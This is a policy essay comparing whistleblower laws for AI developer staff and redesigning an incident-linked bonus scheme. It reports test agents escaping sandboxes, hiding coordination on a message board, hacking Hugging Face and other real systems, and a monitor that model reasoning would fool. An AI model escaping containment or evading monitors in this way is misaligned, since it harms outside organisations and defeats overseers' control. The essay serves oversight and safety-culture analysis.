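Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate on 15 May 2025, and the House has a companion bill, H.R. 3460. The Senate bill was still in committee in July 2026, according to a copy of its record in PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* describes a letter of support from 22 groups and Grassley's concern that severance and confidentiality agreements discourage disclosures.

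The bill would protect reports to Congress, the Justice Department or the employer, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. An employee who won her case could get her job back and double her lost pay. The bill would use the same AIR-21 procedure as the railway statute.

One of the two kinds of problem the proposed law would cover is an "AI security vulnerability", a failure or lapse in security that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire advanced AI technology. This would explicitly protect reports of some near misses, since nobody has to have stolen anything. An engineer who found a model's weights on an unsecured server would be protected if they reported it, even if no outsider had noticed.

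An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public health, public safety or national security. If the company left the faulty prescription model running, the tester's report would fit this definition. But the first person to report a danger may do so before the company has had time to respond, so the bill has a timing problem similar to SB 53's. Congress could fix this by protecting reports of the danger itself.

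The bill would give the third report less protection. A company does not break federal law merely by ignoring its own safety framework, so the employee would have to show that skipping the test left a serious danger unaddressed.

### The European Union

Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act has applied the Whistleblower Directive, Directive 2019/1937, to reports of breaches of the AI Act. The European Commission's AI Office opened a channel for anonymous reports in November 2025, so people who used it before August 2026 could not rely on Article 87. Some could still rely on the Directive, because it already covered subjects such as product safety and data protection.

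The Directive covers more people than SB 53 does, protecting employees in any role as well as contractors, former staff and job applicants. They need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and concerns a breach of the EU rules that the Directive covers. That information can include reasonable suspicions, even about breaches that have not happened but are very likely to. This helps someone who reports an incident before the company's deadline, if she has good reason to think that managers intend to hide it.

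Whether the tester's three reports concern a breach depends on what the AI Act requires. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to things like public health and safety. They must also track and report serious incidents, which can include serious harm to one person's health. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this most capable group if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

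The hospital report would therefore be protected if she reasonably suspected that the company had neglected a duty to prevent or report such harm. The near miss doesn't count as a serious incident because it harmed nobody, but she could report it as evidence that the company was not controlling a systemic risk. She could also report the skipped test if it left such a risk unassessed.

An employee can prove retaliation more easily under the Directive than under SB 53. Once she shows that she made a protected report and suffered a detriment, the court must presume that the detriment was retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it had duly justified grounds. The Directive's examples of retaliation include pay cuts, withheld promotions and negative performance assessments, so the tester would only need to show her report and her bad rating. Under SB 53, she first has to produce evidence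 linking the two, such as their timing or her manager's emails.

She would sue under the national law that implements the Directive, so procedures and compensation vary between countries. The Directive does not say how strong the employer's proof must be. Some courts may accept an explanation that is more likely than not to be true, which would be easier for an employer to meet than California's standard.

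The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives more detail on how developers should treat staff. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Its safety and security chapter calls for signatories to promote a healthy risk culture and lists possible signs of one. These include incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, anonymous surveys showing that staff feel comfortable raising concerns, and internal reporting channels that staff actually use. Another is that the company does not retaliate, including through negative evaluations, against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks.

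These are examples, not separate duties, and the Code is voluntary. But the emphasis on incentives and surveys is useful because it lets a regulator ask, before anyone has lost money, whether a bonus is discouraging reports.

The Directive does not apply in Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters. Staff there rely on the Employment Rights Act, which has no special threshold for AI. The hospital report shows that someone's health "has been" endangered, so it should qualify if the tester reasonably believes that reporting it is in the public interest. The near miss qualifies if she reasonably believes it shows a likely danger. Breaking a voluntary framework qualifies only if it also creates a danger or breaches a legal obligation.

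The table applies these laws to the tester's reports, assuming that she has the belief each law requires.

| Law | Model doubled doses and harmed patients | Model escaped its sandbox but did no damage | Company broke its published framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Not on these facts alone | Only if it reveals a catastrophic danger or a violation | Yes, at a large frontier developer |
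| California, section 1102.5 | Only if it reveals a breach of law | Only if it reveals a breach of law | Yes, at a large frontier developer |
| New York, section 740 | Probably | Only if it reveals a dangerous practice or a violation | From January 2027, at a large frontier developer |
| Illinois, Whistleblower Act | Probably | Only if it reveals a dangerous practice or a violation | From January 2028, at a large frontier developer |
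| EU, AI Act and Directive | If it suggests a breach of EU rules | If it suggests an uncontrolled systemic risk | If it suggests a breach of the AI Act |
| Britain, Employment Rights Act | Yes | If it shows a likely danger | If it shows a danger or breach of a legal obligation |
| Proposed US federal law | If the company failed to respond properly | If it reveals a security lapse or a neglected danger | If it left a serious danger unaddressed |

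### Developers' own policies

A company can promise staff more protection than the law requires, and a clear promise would be most valuable for reports the law doesn't cover. In October 2024, OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy, which invites staff to report suspected breaches of the law or company policy, offers an anonymous hotline and forbids retaliation.

Anthropic made a similar but narrower promise in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it has since rewritten. Staff could anonymously report breaches of that policy, and Anthropic promised to protect them from retaliation. Reports about the officer responsible for the policy could go to the board.

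Google's code of conduct covers Google DeepMind's staff and forbids retaliation against workers who report possible breaches of the code, company policy or the law.

These policies all focus on rule-breaking, so it is unclear how they would treat a near miss in which nobody broke a rule. An engineer who reports that an agent deleted some files that were then restored from a backup might reasonably wonder whether she is "raising a concern" or just doing her job. The policies would be clearer if they named near misses and model failures as protected subjects.

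A general ban on retaliation should cover a manager who lowers an employee's rating for making a report. It is less likely to cover a formula that cuts a whole team's bonuses after an incident, because the company can say it treats everyone alike. The published policies do not seem to address this. They are also less specific than an airline's ASAP agreement about what happens to an employee who reports her own mistake.

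If a company bans retaliation in the framework it publishes under SB 53, the Attorney General can seek a penalty when the company breaks that promise. A ban that appears only in a staff handbook doesn't give the Attorney General that power.

### No decided claims yet

As of October 2026, no court seems to have published a decision on a retaliation claim under SB 53's employee provisions or Article 87 of the AI Act. SB 53 had been in force for only nine months and Article 87 for two, while Thomas's case against CalPortland took more than eight years. Nobody yet knows how judges will interpret terms such as "material risk" and "loss of control", or how much a tester must know about a model's abilities to have reasonable cause to fear a catastrophe.

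From January 2027, California's Attorney General must publish an annual report with anonymised information about the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. The annual report will not include reports that stayed inside a company, so a low number could mean that developers are dealing with concerns themselves, that staff have little to report, or that staff are afraid to report problems.

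## Testing and redesigning an incentive scheme at an AI developer

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published accounts of serious incidents in 2026. The accounts show how staff noticed problems and what happened to the warnings.

### What staff noticed in 2026

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit security flaws. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but they got it by exploiting a server that supplied them with software. They also used that server as a message board, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

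In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using the board to move through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board or its significance. They had the server rebuilt, and the tests resumed. OpenAI now accepts that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the Hugging Face incident.

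Some staff had apparently raised a broader concern months earlier. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a New York Times report that two employees emailed executives to say OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the company could release the models on time. The employees spoke anonymously, but the newspaper had seen messages.

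California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI claims to have learned of the problem from Hugging Face. In OpenAI's published account, however, its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July and staff made the connection the next day. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

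Nobody at Anthropic seems to have noticed when its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during testing. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found three such incidents, the earliest from April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company had told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left a connection open. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress, wrote to Anthropic that nothing in its response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic later found a fourth, from January, which its first search had missed.

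Nothing in these accounts suggests that anybody hid an incident to protect a bonus. OpenAI's staff saw signs, but the people who could have acted on them did not know about them or did not think them serious enough. Anthropic's staff did not know that the connection was open, so no bonus scheme would have made them report it. Pay could matter more to someone who has to judge whether a warning is serious. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that human reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training environments as false positives. It does not say why, and the reviewers may just have been busy.

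Neither company seems to have disclosed whether its bonuses or ratings depend on release dates or incident counts. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blamed the July attack on OpenAI's culture, which he said put growth and speed ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). His allegation about priorities does not establish how OpenAI pays its employees.

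OpenAI's former exit agreements are better documented. Under them, people who left and then spoke out risked losing vested equity, a stake in the company that they had already earned. In 2024 seven former and four current OpenAI employees, along with two people from Google DeepMind, signed an open letter about such terms. Sherry's *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections* reports that they asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism and to create an anonymous way to reach boards and regulators. That May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and was removing the term. The threat could still have kept people quiet, because they could not be sure that OpenAI would never carry it out.

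### A $7,500 bonus

A hypothetical team of 20 engineers works at a large AI developer in California. Each earns $75,000 a quarter and can earn a 10% bonus of $7,500. The whole team loses the bonus if the company's log shows a serious incident that quarter. One engineer finds that she misconfigured a test and that the model contacted an outside server, though this did no harm.

If an employee reports the incident, she loses $7,500 and her team as a whole loses $150,000. If there is a 20% chance that the company will find out anyway, the penalty for concealment, on top of the lost $7,500, has to exceed $7,500 × 0.8 / 0.2 = $30,000 before reporting costs her less on average than concealing.

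The threat of dismissal may not be enough to make her report the mistake. Losing her job could easily cost her a quarter's pay, or $75,000, but that penalty only works if she values what she would lose by reporting at less than $75,000 × 0.2 / 0.8 = $18,750. She would lose her own $7,500 bonus, and her 19 colleagues would lose $142,500 between them. If she counts each dollar they lose as worth at least eight cents of her own, she is better off hiding the mistake.

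An employee could also report an event but call it minor. Her manager has a reason to agree if his bonus depends on the same log. Network Rail's records suggest this danger is real, because much of the later rise in its reportable injuries seems to have come from classifying injuries correctly.

A team that reports every incident might rarely earn this bonus. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If a developer had 80 such events a year, spread at random across ten teams, each team would average two a quarter. A team would then have a chance of e^(−2), or about 14%, of getting through a quarter with none, and about one in 3,000 of doing so four quarters in a row. A manager who saw a team earn the bonus all year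 should suspect that incidents were missing from its log.

### The scheme under five tests

Most tests that tribunals and regulators have developed cover mines or physical injuries, so they would apply to this engineer only by analogy.

The majority in *Swift*, the Dilworth Mine case, would probably have upheld the scheme. They treated an injury and its report as separate events because somebody else could make the report, and here a colleague or an automatic monitor could log the incident. However, the scheme's wording is worse for the employer than Consol's was, because these engineers lose money because of a log entry, while Consol's rules applied to a miner who "experiences" an injury.

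A sensible developer would require engineers to log their own incidents. If the company did so, Joyce Doyle, who dissented in *Swift*, would probably have struck the scheme down. She accepted programmes aimed at unsafe conduct, but 19 of the 20 engineers who would lose this bonus had done nothing unsafe.

The scheme would probably fail the *Franks* test too. A reasonable engineer could easily think that a $7,500 loss and 19 annoyed colleagues would discourage reports, whatever the company intended. Preventing incidents is a legitimate reason for the scheme, but the company could pay people to check their configurations instead, so the scheme is not narrowly tailored. Mine staff could bring this challenge before anyone had reported anything, but SB 53, California's frontier AI law, probably does not allow it.

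OSHA's 2018 test would apply directly if a robot arm had injured someone and the report cost that person a bonus, but OSHA's rule does not cover a report about a server. In the injury case, OSHA would ask whether the company had taken adequate precautions to make staff feel free to report. A hotline and an annual training course might be enough if the prize were small, but probably not if it were $7,500 a quarter.

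The contributing-factor test could be binding law, but only if SB 53 protects her report, for instance because she had good reason to think the company had ignored a promise in its published framework to isolate such tests. In that case her claim is fairly strong, because her report created the log entry and the entry cost her the bonus. The company would have to prove it highly probable that she would have lost the bonus anyway, which is difficult if it had only a one in five chance of finding out without her report.

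The company would reply that the court should consider what would have happened if the same incident had been logged another way, such as by an automatic monitor. The team would then have lost the bonus without her report. American courts have disagreed about this comparison in railway cases, and nobody knows which approach a Californian court would take under SB 53.

If the engineer worked in London and the Employment Rights Act protected her report, a tribunal would consider whether the report had more than a trivial influence on the loss of her bonus. The company's best evidence would be earlier quarters in which the team lost its bonus after a monitor detected an incident that nobody had reported.

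The results change if the company leaves her bonus alone and gives her a written warning for the configuration error.

| Test | Status for this engineer | She loses the bonus | She gets a warning for the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Swift*, majority | Analogy | Probably lawful | Lawful unless the employer has a bad motive or treats her unequally |
| *Swift*, dissent | Analogy | Probably unlawful | Probably lawful, because it targets conduct |
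| *Franks* | Analogy | Probably unlawful | Depends on how far such warnings deter reports |
| OSHA's 2018 test | Analogy, unless someone is injured | Probably unlawful with weak precautions | Lawful if the company enforces the rule when nobody reports |
| Contributing factor | Law in California if SB 53 protects the report | Probably unlawful, unless the court assumes a monitor would have logged it | Unlawful unless the company proves it would have warned her anyway |
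| Separability | Law in Britain if the report qualifies | Depends on whether monitors' findings also cancel bonuses | Lawful if the report had no more than a trivial influence |

### A warning, a late report and a leak

Suppose monitors had caught 12 similar mistakes by other engineers over the previous two years, and the company had issued a warning for only one. It could hardly claim to be nearly certain that it would have warned her without the report. If it had issued warnings for 11, it would have a much better defence. A developer that looks for configuration errors only after somebody reports one would have no such record to rely on.

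Anthropic says that, in line with a "blameless postmortem culture", it approached its fixes after the July review as if it alone were responsible. That remark is about sharing responsibility with its testing partner. It doesn't commit Anthropic to what an airline promises under an ASAP agreement, which is not to discipline employees who report their own errors.

She could also notice the error on 25 September but not report it until 2 October, after the quarter has closed. The delay is easy to defend if she spent the week finding out whether the connection was real. But if she waited so that the team would get its bonus, the company has a good reason to discipline her, even though its own scheme encouraged her to wait.

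Late reporting can do more damage here than it usually does after a sprained back. If other staff reuse her configuration for 500 tests a day, a seven-day delay exposes another 3,500 tests to the open connection. At OpenAI, about six weeks passed between the first signs and the attack on Hugging Face. A developer can therefore reasonably require a report on the day the engineer realises what has happened. But if the company would never have learned of the incident without her late report, it should ignore the delay, as an ASAP committee must.

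Finally, she might send the test's confidential logs to someone outside the company. SB 53 protects a qualifying report to the Attorney General but not one to a journalist, an outside research group or the owner of the server. The logs may also contain passwords or a working method of attack, so sending them could create a new danger, and she could describe the incident without them. A British tribunal could apply *Bolton School*, in which the law protected an IT teacher's warning about a network but not the hacking he did to prove his point.

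A real dispute at OpenAI involves the same question. Around the start of October 2026, the company fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI said all three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The researchers disputed this and said the company was punishing them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers.

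Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to examine the attack. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his statement that OpenAI told him orally it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. He said the company gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job".

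METR is not on SB 53's list of recipients, so the Act would not protect what Korbak told METR. But he says he had also warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. The Act could protect that warning if he gave it to someone with authority over him and had reasonable cause to believe there was a catastrophic danger. OpenAI would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired him anyway. It would need to identify the messages it objected to, show what its policy allowed him to tell METR, and explain how it had treated others who shared similar material. An unexplained oral reason would be far from enough, though OpenAI may have good evidence on all these points that it has not made public.

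*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the three researchers said their dismissals were having a chilling effect on former colleagues, and that twenty House Democrats later asked Altman to protect whistleblowers. At least one other developer faces a similar lawsuit. A former xAI engineer alleges that the company fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about the safety of its chatbot, Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*.

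### Where the comparison with injuries fails

A miner with a broken leg has to tell someone, because he needs a doctor and time off work. The engineer has no injury and may be able to correct her setting in a minute, so her case is more like a near miss or an injury minor enough to hide. Incentives seem most likely to reduce reporting in these cases. Evidence about serious injuries could therefore understate the effect of her bonus on reporting.

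However, a test on a computer usually leaves a much better record than a near miss in a mine. Anthropic found its January incident about seven months later by searching old transcripts. A developer that keeps its transcripts can search them again whenever its tools improve, so an engineer's chance of being caught may rise from 20% now to 80% over a few years. At 80%, a penalty of $1,875 on top of the lost bonus is enough to make concealment unprofitable. This works only if she knows the searches will happen and the company can recover a bonus it has already paid.

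Model failures are also harder to count than injuries. Anthropic counted four incidents across seven test runs because four of the runs attacked the same target. One wrong setting can affect thousands of runs, which a company might log as one incident or as thousands. If a bonus depends on the count, staff have a reason to prefer the definition that produces the smaller number. Inconsistent counting also makes it difficult to look for missing reports by comparing minor events with severe ones, as investigators did at Network Rail.

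Finally, it may take months to work out what went wrong. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than failures of alignment, meaning how well the models' behaviour matches what the developer intends. It later said that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed. After more analysis, it concluded that the models had acted recklessly and had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet. If a company had used the July account to discipline an engineer for leaving the connection open, it would have acted before it understood how much the models' behaviour had contributed. It would also be premature to call the invented incident harmless, because although the engineer knows of no damage, nobody has yet examined what the model did on the server.

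### A redrafted scheme

The original scheme's only rule is that nobody gets the bonus if the log contains a serious incident. The company could replace it with these clauses.

1. Each engineer can earn up to $7,500 a quarter for completing safety checks. An auditor outside the team verifies a random sample of them, and ignores any failure that came to light only because somebody reported it.
2. Managers do not use the number or severity of reported incidents to set anyone's bonus, rating, promotion or equity, including their own. If a report delays a release, every deadline tied to pay moves back by the same amount.
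3. The company does not discipline staff for honest mistakes they report, or use their reports as evidence against them. It may require training or restrict someone's access while they complete it. It may discipline anyone who deliberately bypasses a control, takes an obvious and serious risk, falsifies a record or knowingly conceals an incident.
4. An investigator who does not work for the team, and whose pay does not depend on releases, decides how serious an incident is. The investigator can stop a test, choose which period to examine, and withhold reporters' names from the people who set their pay.
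5. Twice a year an outside auditor compares staff reports with system records, reviews a sample of dismissed warnings, and compares reporters' pay and ratings with those of similar colleagues. The board and the staff both see the results.

The checks in clause 1 could come from Anthropic's August guidance for its testing partners. Under that guidance, testers should confirm before every evaluation that the sandbox has no internet access, make sure the task is solvable, and state in the prompt which systems are off limits. A second person can verify all three without waiting for anything to go wrong.

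The second half of clause 1 matters because the engineer's report reveals that she did not check her configuration properly. If she lost the payment for the check as a result, reporting would cost her money, as it did under the old scheme. With a random sample, her chance of losing the payment is the same whether she reports or not. Reporting then costs her nothing in pay, while hiding the incident costs her $1,500 on average, given a 20% chance of discovery and a $7,500 penalty.

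Clause 2 covers release dates because a bonus for shipping a model on time can discourage reporting as much as a bonus for a clean log. If the team earns $150,000 for releasing by 30 September and a report leads to a two-week pause, the reporter has cost everyone the same money as before. Moving the deadline removes most of that loss, but staff who hold equity may still lose money if the delay hurts the company, and no clause in a bonus scheme can prevent that.

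Under clause 3 the engineer keeps her clean record, but she may have to retrain before she configures another test. The company could still dismiss someone who opened the connection on purpose to get better results. Clause 3 does not protect an engineer who reports doing this, so she has less reason to come forward. The company should probably accept that some misconduct will stay hidden, because the alternative is to excuse people who knowingly put outsiders at risk.

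OpenAI has already adopted part of clause 4. It says it is setting clearer rules on when staff must escalate concerns, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The on-call engineer therefore no longer has to prove that a problem is serious before stopping an expensive test.

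The investigator also needs to be free to examine the relevant evidence. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another safety research organisation, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That excluded the late May sightings and the 27 June alert, which matter most for understanding why warnings did not lead to action. Anthropic's later agreement with METR is broader. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it.

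Clause 5 uses the one big advantage that AI developers have over mines, which is that they can search transcripts for incidents. For its second search, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had a model review the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. But the company found that one of its new kinds of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, in which a model uploaded malicious software to a public site. The monitor would have classified the environment as simulated because of the model's reasoning. An engineer who knows that the environment is connected to the real internet can catch such an incident, so the company still needs her report.

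The comparison of pay will be weak evidence at first. If only three of the 20 engineers file reports in a year, ordinary differences between people could explain a lower average rating among those three. The auditor should combine data from several teams and years, and read the individual cases in the meantime.

### Carelessness, trivial reports and leaks

Critics could say that the new scheme protects careless engineers. This objection is more serious here than in aviation or mining. A pilot who sets the wrong altitude is on the aircraft, and a miner who ignores a loose roof may be under it when it falls. The engineer works in an office, and her model might attack the systems of strangers. If she also loses no money for a mistake, she may take less care.

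The old bonus would have to make people much more careful to be worth keeping, though. In an invented example, a reported mistake has a 1% chance of leading to real harm, because the company fixes it, and a hidden one has a 5% chance. Under the old scheme staff report 20% of mistakes, so the average risk per mistake is 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 5% = 4.2%. Under the new one they report 80%, and the average risk is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.8%. The old scheme does less harm overall only if it prevents more than 57% of the mistakes that people would make under the new one (1 − 1.8/4.2). A company with very good monitoring would benefit less from extra reports, but it would also have less need to frighten its staff, because it could pay them for checks and see whether they did them.

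Staff may also start reporting everything, particularly if the company pays for each report. The redrafted scheme does not pay for reports, but removing the penalty will probably still bring in more trivial ones, and a tired reviewer might dismiss the one that matters. If the team files 200 reports a month and each takes 15 minutes to assess, that is 150 hours a quarter. At the engineers' rate of pay, $75,000 for about 520 hours, the work costs roughly $21,600, or about a seventh of the old bonus pool. The company can reduce this by grouping duplicates, but it should not punish people for reporting too much. It also has to keep checking dismissed reports, since Anthropic's experience suggests that reviewers can be wrong about which reports are false positives.

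The objection about leaks is the hardest to answer, because AI developers do have secrets worth protecting. A description of how a model escaped could help someone else's model do the same. A company that encourages people to talk about failures will find that some of them talk to the wrong people. It could add a sixth clause:

6. Staff may report to anyone the law allows, and to the outside reviewers on a list the company publishes internally. The list states what each reviewer may receive. The company does not use exit agreements or equity to discourage these reports, and if it disciplines someone for sharing information, it gives them the specific reasons in writing.

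This clause still lets the company dismiss an engineer who posts its logs online. It would have made a dispute like Korbak's easier to resolve, because both sides could have checked his messages to METR against a written list. The ban on using equity matters because the sums can be large. A former employee with $1 million of vested equity has 133 times as much to lose as the engineer with her $7,500 bonus.

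The company should give the outside reviewers secure access to its systems, so that staff can point them to a record instead of sending a copy. Some staff will still go to the press if they think managers and reviewers are ignoring a danger. The company can make that less likely by telling each employee who reports an incident what it found and what it fixed, and by letting an employee who disagrees take the matter to the board.
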